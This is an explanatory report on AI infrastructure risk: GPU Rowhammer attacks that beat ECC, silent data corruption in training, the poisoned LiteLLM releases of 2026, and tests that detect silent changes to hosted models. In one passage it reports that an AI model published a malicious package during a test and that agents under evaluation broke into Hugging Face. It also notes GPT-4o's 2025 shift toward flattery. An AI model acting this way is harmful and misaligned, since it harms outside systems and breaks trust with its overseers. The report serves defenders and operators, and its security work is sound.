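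At this point, ECC still stopped all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced so many flips that two or three often fell close together. Earlier attacks had divided their activations equally between decoy rows, which divert the memory's defence, and the rows that cause the flips. GPUThor exploits the discovery that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, and concentrates on the rows that cause the flips in between.

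| Attack | GPUs | Flips per GB, ECC off | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | No |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 | No |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | No |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 | No |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 73,000 to 378,000 | Yes, on the A6000 |

With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the A6000 could detect but not correct, and one triple flip that the hardware miscorrected by flipping a fourth bit. Each detected error crashed the GPU. These crashes came about once an hour, and recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes, so they alone could keep a service offline for much of the day. The researchers also used both kinds of error to take control of the computer, although the attack using detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off. They needed about four days to find suitable bits and under two minutes for the attack itself.

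GPUThor produced no bit flips on the HBM GPUs the researchers tried, or on newer GDDR6 cards. Large language models usually run on HBM GPUs, so the proven danger is mainly to shared workstation cards. A defence that has stopped known attack patterns may still fail against a new one, as ECC did within about a year.

OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computing, passed on NVIDIA's advice to use ECC and the IOMMU together and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. NVIDIA warns that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. Monitoring is also limited because the GPU's count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand.

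### Chips that compute wrongly

ECC checks stored data but not the circuits that multiply and add. A flaw in those circuits can make a chip return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Factory tests may have missed the flaw, or it may have developed with wear, and it may cause errors only at certain temperatures or under heavy load.

These errors often differ from those caused by Rowhammer. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used more than three million hours of simulation to study faults throughout a GPU's circuits. Single flipped bits were a minority of the resulting errors, which also included zeros, infinities and NaN ("not a number"). Experiments that flip one random bit to imitate a faulty chip may therefore be misleading.

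In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed its tests, instead of simulating faults. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using a compiler that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference came from a fault, not from normal rounding differences between chips.

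On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers from the attention layers' forward computation were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that test. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the gradients were never off by more than 5.1% in overall size.

In training from scratch, the loss (the model's prediction error) looked the same on every machine, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the weights were drifting away from those on the healthy machine. One machine worked perfectly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

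The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on six question-answering tasks. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one did, and their answers differed no more than if someone had shuffled the training data. The exception was a machine whose loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, and whose model scored 0%, compared with 90.79% for the healthy machine's model. On another task, the same machine's model scored 84.7%, slightly above the healthy machine's 83.8%.

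The researchers trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects more visible than in a run where thousands of healthy machines dilute them. But a longer run gives errors more time to cause a jump in the loss. One machine produced errors at every step when the researchers compared results once per step, but only rarely when they compared every layer, probably because the extra checks lowered the load on the chip.

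### How often it happens and how operators find it

The table collects counts from large training jobs. Ma and colleagues cite those for Llama 3 and Gemini.

| Training | Scale | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 405B | 16,000 H100 GPUs, 54 days | 6 interruptions |
| Google's Gemini | Not given | An estimated one event every week or two |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) | About 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, including other numerical errors |
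| *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* | 35 million GPU-hours | 18 incidents, 13 faulty GPUs |

The Llama 3 figures work out to one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and the figures in the last row to one incident per 1.9 million. The two rates are fairly close, considering that the Llama 3 count includes only corruption that stopped the job. Ordinary memory failures are more common and caused 155 interruptions in the run on 32,000 GPUs.

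At the higher rate, a shop with one GPU would wait about 220 years on average for an incident. That average is misleading because the incidents come from a few defective chips that fail repeatedly. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured accelerators already known to be defective. The median chip produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. If the shop rented such a chip, its model might occasionally give an odd reply, which customers would probably blame on the model.

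Cloud companies test for these chips before customers use them. In the process Ma and colleagues describe, the company stresses each new machine and has it train a small language model, then compares the results with stored correct values. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns the machine. But a training job may occupy a machine for months, and some of the 15 had passed their tests and then become faulty during use.

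Operators therefore also need checks that run during training:

- **Repeating the work.** A spare machine recomputes part of the job, and any difference reveals a fault. Google did something like this for Gemini. Ma and colleagues consider recomputation the most reliable method, after finding that checksums on matrix multiplications missed errors and raised false alarms.
- **Checking suspicious results.** AEGIS, the system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, uses a light test to find possible errors and a stricter one to confirm them. It slowed training by 0.86%.
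- **Redoing a step.** Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for updates that seem harmful and recompute the latest step. This worked against simulated faults in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.
- **Protecting the weakest parts.** Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that simulated faults did lasting harm in the part of attention that decides which earlier tokens matter. Recomputing that part, along with two cheaper measures, took 1.65 to 6.76% more time.

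When a job goes wrong, engineers have to find the responsible machine among thousands. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes running the same short training job on one machine at a time, with identical data and deterministic operations. A machine that ends with different weights from the others is faulty. The deterministic kernels that some engines offer are useful here too, because without them an engineer cannot easily tell a small fault from harmless rounding.

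A new type of accelerator brings new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD's MI350X to its NVIDIA machines, its engineers had to resolve silent corruption, among other problems, at scale. The rate of failed training jobs has since fallen by more than half from its peak, and training losses on the two makes of chip now agree to within 0.3%.

### Drivers and firmware as cause and cure

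When an A6000 detects an error it cannot correct, its driver and firmware stop all running programs and, at the next reset, replace the damaged memory row with a spare. After a ninth such error in one section of memory, the card reports itself as defective. This process repairs ordinary wear, but the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs. GPUThor exploited that delay, during which the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table.

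Drivers are also supposed to keep users' data apart. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that many GPUs failed to do this for local memory, the small, fast memory that a kernel uses for intermediate results. The attacker repeatedly runs a kernel that reads this memory without first writing to it, and collects what the previous program left there. If that program was running a language model, the leftover data can be enough to reconstruct the model's replies to another user. The attack doesn't change the model's output, so the victim sees no sign of it. A driver can prevent the leak by clearing local memory between programs, but GPU makers patched the flaw unevenly.

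Flaws in drivers and firmware continue to appear. In 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that a fault in NVIDIA's driver, CVE-2025-23278, could let an attacker tamper with data. It also listed several flaws in SROOT, part of the firmware of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer, one of which could also allow tampering. An update called OTA0 fixed them, but by August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security was telling DGX Spark owners, in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), to update again. A week earlier, its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) had covered Triton, NVIDIA's software for serving models.

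Installing these fixes is not always simple. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* describes driver flaws from May 2026 that could lead to data tampering or let an attacker run code, and tells GeForce owners to install version 596.36 or later. In the NVIDIA forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a user asks whether one flaw from the same bulletin, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, needs patching when an attacker would already need access to the machine. The GPUs are in Dell servers at a financial company, on a network with no outside connection. Dell had referred the question to NVIDIA, but there was no NVIDIA support contract. Isolation reduces the risk, but it does not protect against someone inside the company or a malicious package that an employee installs.

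A driver update could also change a model's answers on a healthy chip. Some programs contain kernels in an intermediate form that the driver translates into instructions for the particular GPU, and a new driver may translate them differently. Cankaya's comparison of CUDA versions did not separate the driver's effect from that of the numerical libraries. An operator can test the driver's effect by running a few prompts with deterministic kernels, updating only the driver, then repeating the run and comparing the logits.

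### Reading and attesting firmware versions

An administrator can read the driver and firmware versions with the manufacturer's tools. NVIDIA's nvidia-smi reports the versions of the driver, the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the card) and, on recent GPUs, the firmware of the processor that manages the chip. AMD's amd-smi does the same for AMD accelerators. An operator can save this output with each test result.

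These readings pass through the driver and operating system, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. Administrators can also alter some of the card's own records. The GPUThor researchers rewrote the data stored on the A6000 before each reset so that the card would not replace damaged rows.

Attestation gives a customer stronger evidence. NVIDIA offers it on the H100 and later data-centre GPUs in a mode called confidential computing, and it works roughly as follows:

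1. The customer's program sends the GPU a random number.
2. The GPU returns that number with hashes of its firmware, signed with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The program checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates, which shows that the reply came from a genuine GPU.
4. It compares the hashes with the values that NVIDIA publishes for each firmware version.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old report. The cloud company has to offer this mode, and a customer who uses a model through a hosted endpoint also needs the provider to attest the rest of the service. A valid report shows which firmware the GPU loaded, but a chip with a faulty multiplier would still pass, as would one whose memory changed afterwards. Each customer has a whole GPU in this mode, so customers don't share GPU memory, which the GPUHammer attack required.

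## The poisoned LiteLLM releases of March 2026

When a package contains malicious code, operators install that code themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to reach their models. They had used a poisoned security scanner to steal the credential they needed from LiteLLM's build system.

### A package that holds many keys

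Suppose the kettle shop uses one provider's model to answer customers, a cheaper one to sort e-mails, and a third when the other two are down. Each provider may expect requests in a different format. LiteLLM accepts requests in a single format and translates them for each provider. It is available as a Python library or as a gateway, a central server that gives a whole company access to more than 100 models, spreads the load and tracks spending.

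LiteLLM needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account, for each provider. Researchers at the security company Check Point say in TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* that such keys give "direct, billable access to AI providers with no further authentication required". A gateway may also hold cloud and database passwords, and every prompt and reply passes through it.

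LiteLLM also runs on machines whose owners never chose it, because other packages depend on it. Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 such packages (cited in Willison, 2026). PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public site from which Python's installer, pip, normally downloads packages. Its *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM installations at 15 to 20 million a week.

### From the scanner to PyPI

The chain began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source program that finds known vulnerabilities in software. Around the end of February, attackers exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token, according to Akamai (2026). On 19 March they used stolen access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action,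 the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A tag is a readable name for one state of the code, and someone with enough access can point it to different code.

LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the series of automatic steps that test, scan and publish each release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes a step that downloaded the latest Trivy version during builds. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses at LiteLLM, which they run:

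- The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version.
- All steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
- The publishing credentials were permanent, and the pipeline kept them in environment variables.

Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their understanding at the time. PyPI is more definite and attributes the malicious releases to an API token exposed through Trivy.

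The attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI without changing the source code on GitHub, so a developer who checked that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module, so a program that used only the library might not have triggered it. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs at startup, so any program using that Python installation could trigger the malware.

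The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials and database passwords, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. Endor Labs, cited in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, found that it also tried to spread through clusters of machines and could install a lasting backdoor that fetched further programs. None of these accounts describes a change in the models' replies. The kettle shop's assistant could have kept answering correctly while the attackers copied its keys, so a quality test would not have revealed the theft.

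A bug in the malware helped expose the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that in 1.82.8, each new Python process ran the startup file again and started another. Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. Willison describes how McMahon used Claude to confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious file before reporting it to PyPI.

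### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the exposure as about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, while Hnyk used a figure of 46 minutes. Okta (2026) warned anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00, which is more than five hours.

PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, when it blocked further downloads. This is the best of these figures because PyPI received both the upload and the reports. Nobody reported the packages for the first 1 hour and 19 minutes, so they must have been available for longer than 40 minutes. The five-hour window is longer because it runs to a time by which LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages, which they did after the quarantine.

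The difference affects which logs an operator needs to search. If the upload was at 10:39, the quarantine began at about 13:11 by PyPI's figure. The log-scanning scripts on LiteLLM's page cover 08:00 to 12:44, so an operator who uses them should extend the search to 16:00.

### Downloads, victims and claims

The published figures measure different things:

| Figure | Who gives it | What kind of evidence it is |
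|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 downloads | PyPI | A count by the site itself |
| 46,996 downloads | Hnyk | A count from PyPI's public data, for 46 minutes |
| "Hundreds of thousands" of downloads | Okta | A rough estimate from monthly totals |
| 2,488 corporate domains | Hudson Rock | An estimate from a stolen archive of 153 GB |
| Close to 2,500 organisations | CloudSEK | An estimate |
| Over 300 GB of stolen data | The attackers | A claim without evidence |

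PyPI's count works out to about 780 downloads a minute and Hnyk's to about 1,020, so the two totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. Neither total is the number of victims, because an automatic build system may download the same package many times a day, and a downloaded copy of 1.82.7 may never have run.

The two estimates of affected organisations date from August and are reported in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Hudson Rock linked the archive to companies including AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, but this does not confirm that the attackers broke into those companies. A company's domain can appear in stolen data because someone elsewhere had a login for one of its services. The malware searched for AWS credentials, for example, so AWS would probably appear even if nobody at Amazon had installed LiteLLM. The two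 estimates are close, but that is weak confirmation if both firms examined the same data.

Within days of the LiteLLM releases, the attackers also published malicious versions of telnyx, a communications company's Python package. These versions stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces both compromises to the Trivy breach, so the telnyx compromise did not necessarily result from LiteLLM's.

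### Which safeguards would have stopped it

LiteLLM's maintainers could have protected everyone by keeping the project's publishing credentials where the scanner couldn't access them. Users could also have protected themselves by pinning an older version or waiting a few hours before installing a new one. The table covers the six main safeguards.

| Safeguard | At LiteLLM, against the poisoned Trivy | At a user, against the poisoned LiteLLM |
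|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Yes, for a direct download of an older Trivy | Yes, if it also covers indirect dependencies |
| Hash check | Yes, with a hash from before 19 March | Yes, with a hash from before 24 March |
| Waiting period | Yes, if someone exposed the bad release in time | Yes, with any delay over 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably, because no permanent PyPI token would exist to steal | Protected by LiteLLM's use of them |
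| Signed provenance | Only if Trivy's releases had it and LiteLLM checked it | Only if LiteLLM already used it and the user's installer required it |
| Isolation of secrets | Yes | Partly, by limiting what the malware could take |

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies, unlike the company's scanning step. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. Of the dependent packages that Hnyk counted, 88% had no version limit that would have excluded the malicious releases. Package developers often leave the version range open so that their package works alongside others, which means the developer of the final application has to pin everything.

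Operators who stayed on version 1.82.6, the last clean release before the attack, avoided the malware but were still exposed to CVE-2026-42208. This flaw in how the gateway checked API keys could expose its database. LiteLLM (2026) lists 1.83.7 as the earliest version with the fix.

Pinning to a hash helps when an attacker changes the file behind an existing name. On PyPI, it would have added little to pinning an exact version, because the attackers used new version numbers. But a project that had pinned trivy-action to one of the 75 altered tags would have run the malicious code, while one that had pinned it to a commit hash would not. PyPI recommends commit hashes for this reason. It also warns that `pip freeze` records only package names and versions, so its output is not a proper lockfile.

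**Waiting.** The installer uv can already ignore recent releases, and PyPI's report announced a similar setting for pip 26.1. A delay of three days looks like this:

```
[tool.uv]                       in a uv settings file
exclude-newer = "P3D"

[install]                       in pip's settings file
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected users from both the LiteLLM and the telnyx malware by a wide margin. The delay works only if somebody examines the releases in the meantime. Security researchers scan PyPI for malware, but in this case it also helped that McMahon had installed the package and that the malware crashed his machine. Quieter malware, or malware that did nothing for a week, might go undetected for more than three days.

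Waiting also delays fixes. LiteLLM argues that attackers with AI agents can now turn a published security fix into an attack before users upgrade, so it plans to send the most serious fixes privately to customers first. PyPI recommends combining the delay with a vulnerability scanner. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default.

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature provides **short-lived credentials**. A build service such as GitHub proves which project is publishing, and the project receives a token that soon expires. The attackers used LiteLLM's permanent token to publish from outside its normal release process, which they could not have done with an expired token. But a poisoned scanner running in the same job as the publishing step could request a fresh token, so this safeguard works best when the publishing step is also isolated. LiteLLM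 and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishers after the attacks.

PyPI uses the term "attestation" for a signed statement that records which workflow built a package. It describes attestations as a way for users to notice that a release did not come from the usual workflow. LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishers in March, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual. An installer that does not check attestations would have accepted the package anyway.

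Dholakia and Jaff decided to isolate unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing from one another. Users can also isolate LiteLLM by running it in a container without SSH keys or cloud administrator passwords, and by blocking connections to unknown addresses. But the gateway needs the providers' keys to work, so malware inside it can always read them. Spending limits on each key would reduce the financial loss.

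### A second compromise through the repaired pipeline

According to the company, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections LiteLLM had added since March: a private repository for releases, Trusted Publishers, signed Docker images, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. The company had loosened the laptop restriction that week so that two engineers could release daily fixes.

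Early reports suggested that the attackers had found GitHub tokens in an internal server's logs, probably through a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM later said parts of its first account were inaccurate or incomplete. Its final analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), gives a simpler cause. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a file to a public repository that contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

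On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker used that token to obtain tokens for two engineers, then started the release with one and approved it with the other. Two-person approval protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but here a single attacker controlled both accounts.

The release was on PyPI for about an hour and 40 minutes. According to the security company Wiz, it was downloaded about 49,000 times. This time the attackers also replaced public Docker images, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", so users of the official image were no longer safe unless they had pinned it to an older version. The malicious code again ran whenever Python started.

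Socket, a supply-chain security company, says LiteLLM was downloaded about 23 million times a week by then, or 2,280 times a minute. By PyPI's method from March, the October figures would mean about a fifth of installations fetched the newest version, compared with 40 to 50% before. More users may have started to pin versions or wait before installing new ones, but the two download counts come from different tools and may not be comparable.

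The signature did not protect users who checked only that it was valid. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build records gave the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real name, "BerriAI/litellm", does not have. A program that compared the exact name with a stored one would have rejected the image, though a person might well have missed the hyphen.

Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen AWS credentials to find out which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. In November, LiteLLM switched from signing releases with a stored key to keyless signing, according to an update in its incident reports (LiteLLM, 2026). Keyless signing leaves no long-term key to steal, but it would not by itself have prevented the October attack, in which the attacker used the real pipeline to do the signing.

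### Other poisoned AI packages

Attackers had reached AI developers through PyPI before. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton, which had the same name as a dependency that PyTorch kept on its own server for its nightly test builds. pip chose the copy on PyPI, and for several days people who installed the nightly build on Linux received a program that copied files, including SSH keys. The attacker needed no stolen credential, so better protection of PyTorch's publishing tokens would not have helped, but a lockfile with hashes would have rejected the substitute.

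The attack on Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software, resembled LiteLLM's October compromise more closely. In December 2024, attackers got code into the project's automated build process, which then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. These came from the project's genuine workflow, so their provenance alone did not show that they had been tampered with. The attackers later published two more versions with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

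In May 2026, an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud poisoned more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the client library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but the attack did not affect it because its developers had written their own code to call Mistral's API instead of installing the client library.

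AI agents have also caused such incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a test. The same month, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face.

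## Hosted models that change under an unchanged name

A customer who pins every package still identifies a hosted model only by its name, and the provider can change what runs under that name. Researchers have built tests that detect such changes from the model's replies alone, but the tests differ in which changes they treat as acceptable.

### What a model name fixes

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what a provider may change behind an endpoint: the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the customer's text), the documents the model can search, the filters that block misuse, the sampling settings, the engine and the hardware. A provider may also serve different versions to different regions or groups of customers while testing an update. Some changes happen without the provider's approval. Chauvin,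 Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of xAI's Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Providers offer dated snapshots for customers who want stability. The name "gpt-4o" is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer version, while "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is supposed to refer to the same version for as long as it exists. Ristea and Mavroudis object that the date fixes only the name. The provider can still replace everything around the weights, and a customer cannot check that the weights are the same. The faults in Claude's service in 2025 all occurred under unchanged model names.

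In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4o a week earlier could not tell from the name whether the results still applied.

Attempts to measure such changes go back to 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Critics objected that much of this decline came from a change in format. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test tried to run as part of the program. A company that ran the replies automatically would still have seen failures, but the model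 had not necessarily become worse at programming. Chauvin and colleagues add that OpenAI had openly released the two as separate versions, so the study is not evidence of silent change.

### One token every hour

Repeating a benchmark often enough to catch an unannounced change is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

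Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes. They send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and use only the logprobs that some APIs return for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Fine-tuning or quantisation usually alters all of a model's weights, so it shifts these logprobs even when the prompt is unrelated to the purpose of the change.

The same request rarely returns exactly the same logprobs, because the batch and the GPU vary. A tester who compared two single replies would therefore see a difference almost every time. Logprob tracking compares averages instead:

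1. Collect N replies from each period. Chauvin and colleagues used ten in their laboratory tests.
2. Average each token's logprob over each group. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing value cannot be higher.
3. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ|

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of (−0.10, −2.50, −4.00) in the first group and (−0.14, −2.40, −4.10) in the second. The absolute differences are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, so S = 0.24 / 3 = 0.08.

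A permutation test can show whether 0.08 is large compared with the logprobs' normal fluctuation. The tester pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If nothing has changed, the period a reply came from makes no difference, so many of the random splits will give an S of 0.08 or more. If only 10 of 1,000 splits do, the p-value is 1%, and the tester concludes that the endpoint has probably changed.

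The groups must be large enough to allow a low p-value. With three replies in each, there are only 20 ways to divide the replies, and the real grouping always ties with the one that swaps the two groups, so the p-value can't fall below 10%. With ten in each, there are 184,756 ways, so the minimum is far lower.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models of up to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of them. The second column below gives the chance that a test on an altered model produces a larger difference than a test on an unaltered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

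| Method | Score over all alterations | Smallest share of weights whose deletion it reliably detected | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024, the smallest tested | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token replies | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning but had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

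The main obstacle is access to logprobs. Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned them. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and return stored numbers, or refuse to serve such short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

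Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. For this they replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule. They compared each window of 24 replies with the next and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less probable, so the 0.08 in the example is far below the threshold.

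The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint monitored for a year, or two for six months each.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
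| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because the weights are public. The share is this high partly because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, closed models account for 3 of the changes and 11.3 of the 42.8 endpoint-years. That is about one change per endpoint every four years, compared with roughly one a year for open models, though the closed-model rate is based on only three changes.

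There were slightly fewer than 37 separate events, because two changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same endpoint. Not all of them affected the model. In one case at Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because someone had altered the tokenizer.

Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes the researchers had seen by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change. Jumps this large are unlikely to be random fluctuation, but a move to other GPUs or a new engine could have caused some of them, and the strict rule must have missed many smaller changes. OpenAI's count of zero therefore means no large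 jumps, but there may have been smaller changes.

### Telling a substitute from a different set-up

Many customers buy access through resellers, which pass requests on to another company's model. A reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model and still charging for the expensive one. Resellers and hosts often return only text, so logprob tracking may not be possible. A test for substitution also has to avoid flagging honest hosts, whose outputs can differ from the model developer's because they use different engines, settings and chips.

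Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, allow for very little. They treat any difference in the distribution of replies as a reason to flag an endpoint. The tester gives the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model the same 20 to 25 prompts, ten times each, and counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. Let P and P′ be replies from the trusted copy and Q and Q′ replies from the endpoint, and let k be the similarity of two replies. The distance between the two sources is

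MMD = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

where E is the average over all pairs. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 40% of positions, two from the endpoint at 48%, and one from each at 36%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.48 − 0.72 = 0.16. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Random regrouping again shows whether 0.16 could be chance.

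Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint with the published weights in both fp32 and fp16 and flagged it only if it differed from both. Number format was the only variation they accepted in advance. Each test cost less than a dollar. In summer 2024, they flagged 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, including all four at Perplexity and three of four at Amazon Bedrock.

A flag does not show what the host did. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the published Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which suggests a different model. But its replies were also less varied than the reference replies, and a sampling setting could have the same effect. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two companies to disclose changes that could affect the output, in its case quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

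*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers and found, for example, that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's on two benchmarks. A pass proves even less than a failure. The paper warns that a reseller that passes may still be serving something else, because the test covers only the sampled replies.

#### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which facts a model recalls and ignores the style of its replies. It relies on facts for which a model repeats one answer that other models often don't give, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. These facts lie between common ones, which every model answers correctly, and very obscure ones, for which a model gives a different answer each time. A wrong answer identifies the model just as well, provided the model always repeats it.

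The tester collects 100 to 700 such questions from the official API and keeps those that get the same answer under varied prompts and settings. The tester then asks the official model all of them again to measure how often its answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on three of 224 questions (1.3%). Because three is a small count, the test assumes the true rate could be as high as 4.4%, the upper limit at 99% confidence. It flags a reseller's endpoint only once about 16 of the 224 answers (7%) differ from the official ones.

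This approach separated models well in Fang and colleagues' experiments. It caught all 155 substitutions of a model from the same or a lower price tier. It never flagged the genuine model in 16 trials, or in 28 later ones that included 13 newer models, though with only 44 trials the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.6%. The test also passed nine hosts that served models in 8-bit or 4-bit formats. Whether that is an advantage depends on the customer. The kettle shop would probably want to know that its host had switched to 4-bit weights, because quantisation can affect refusals.

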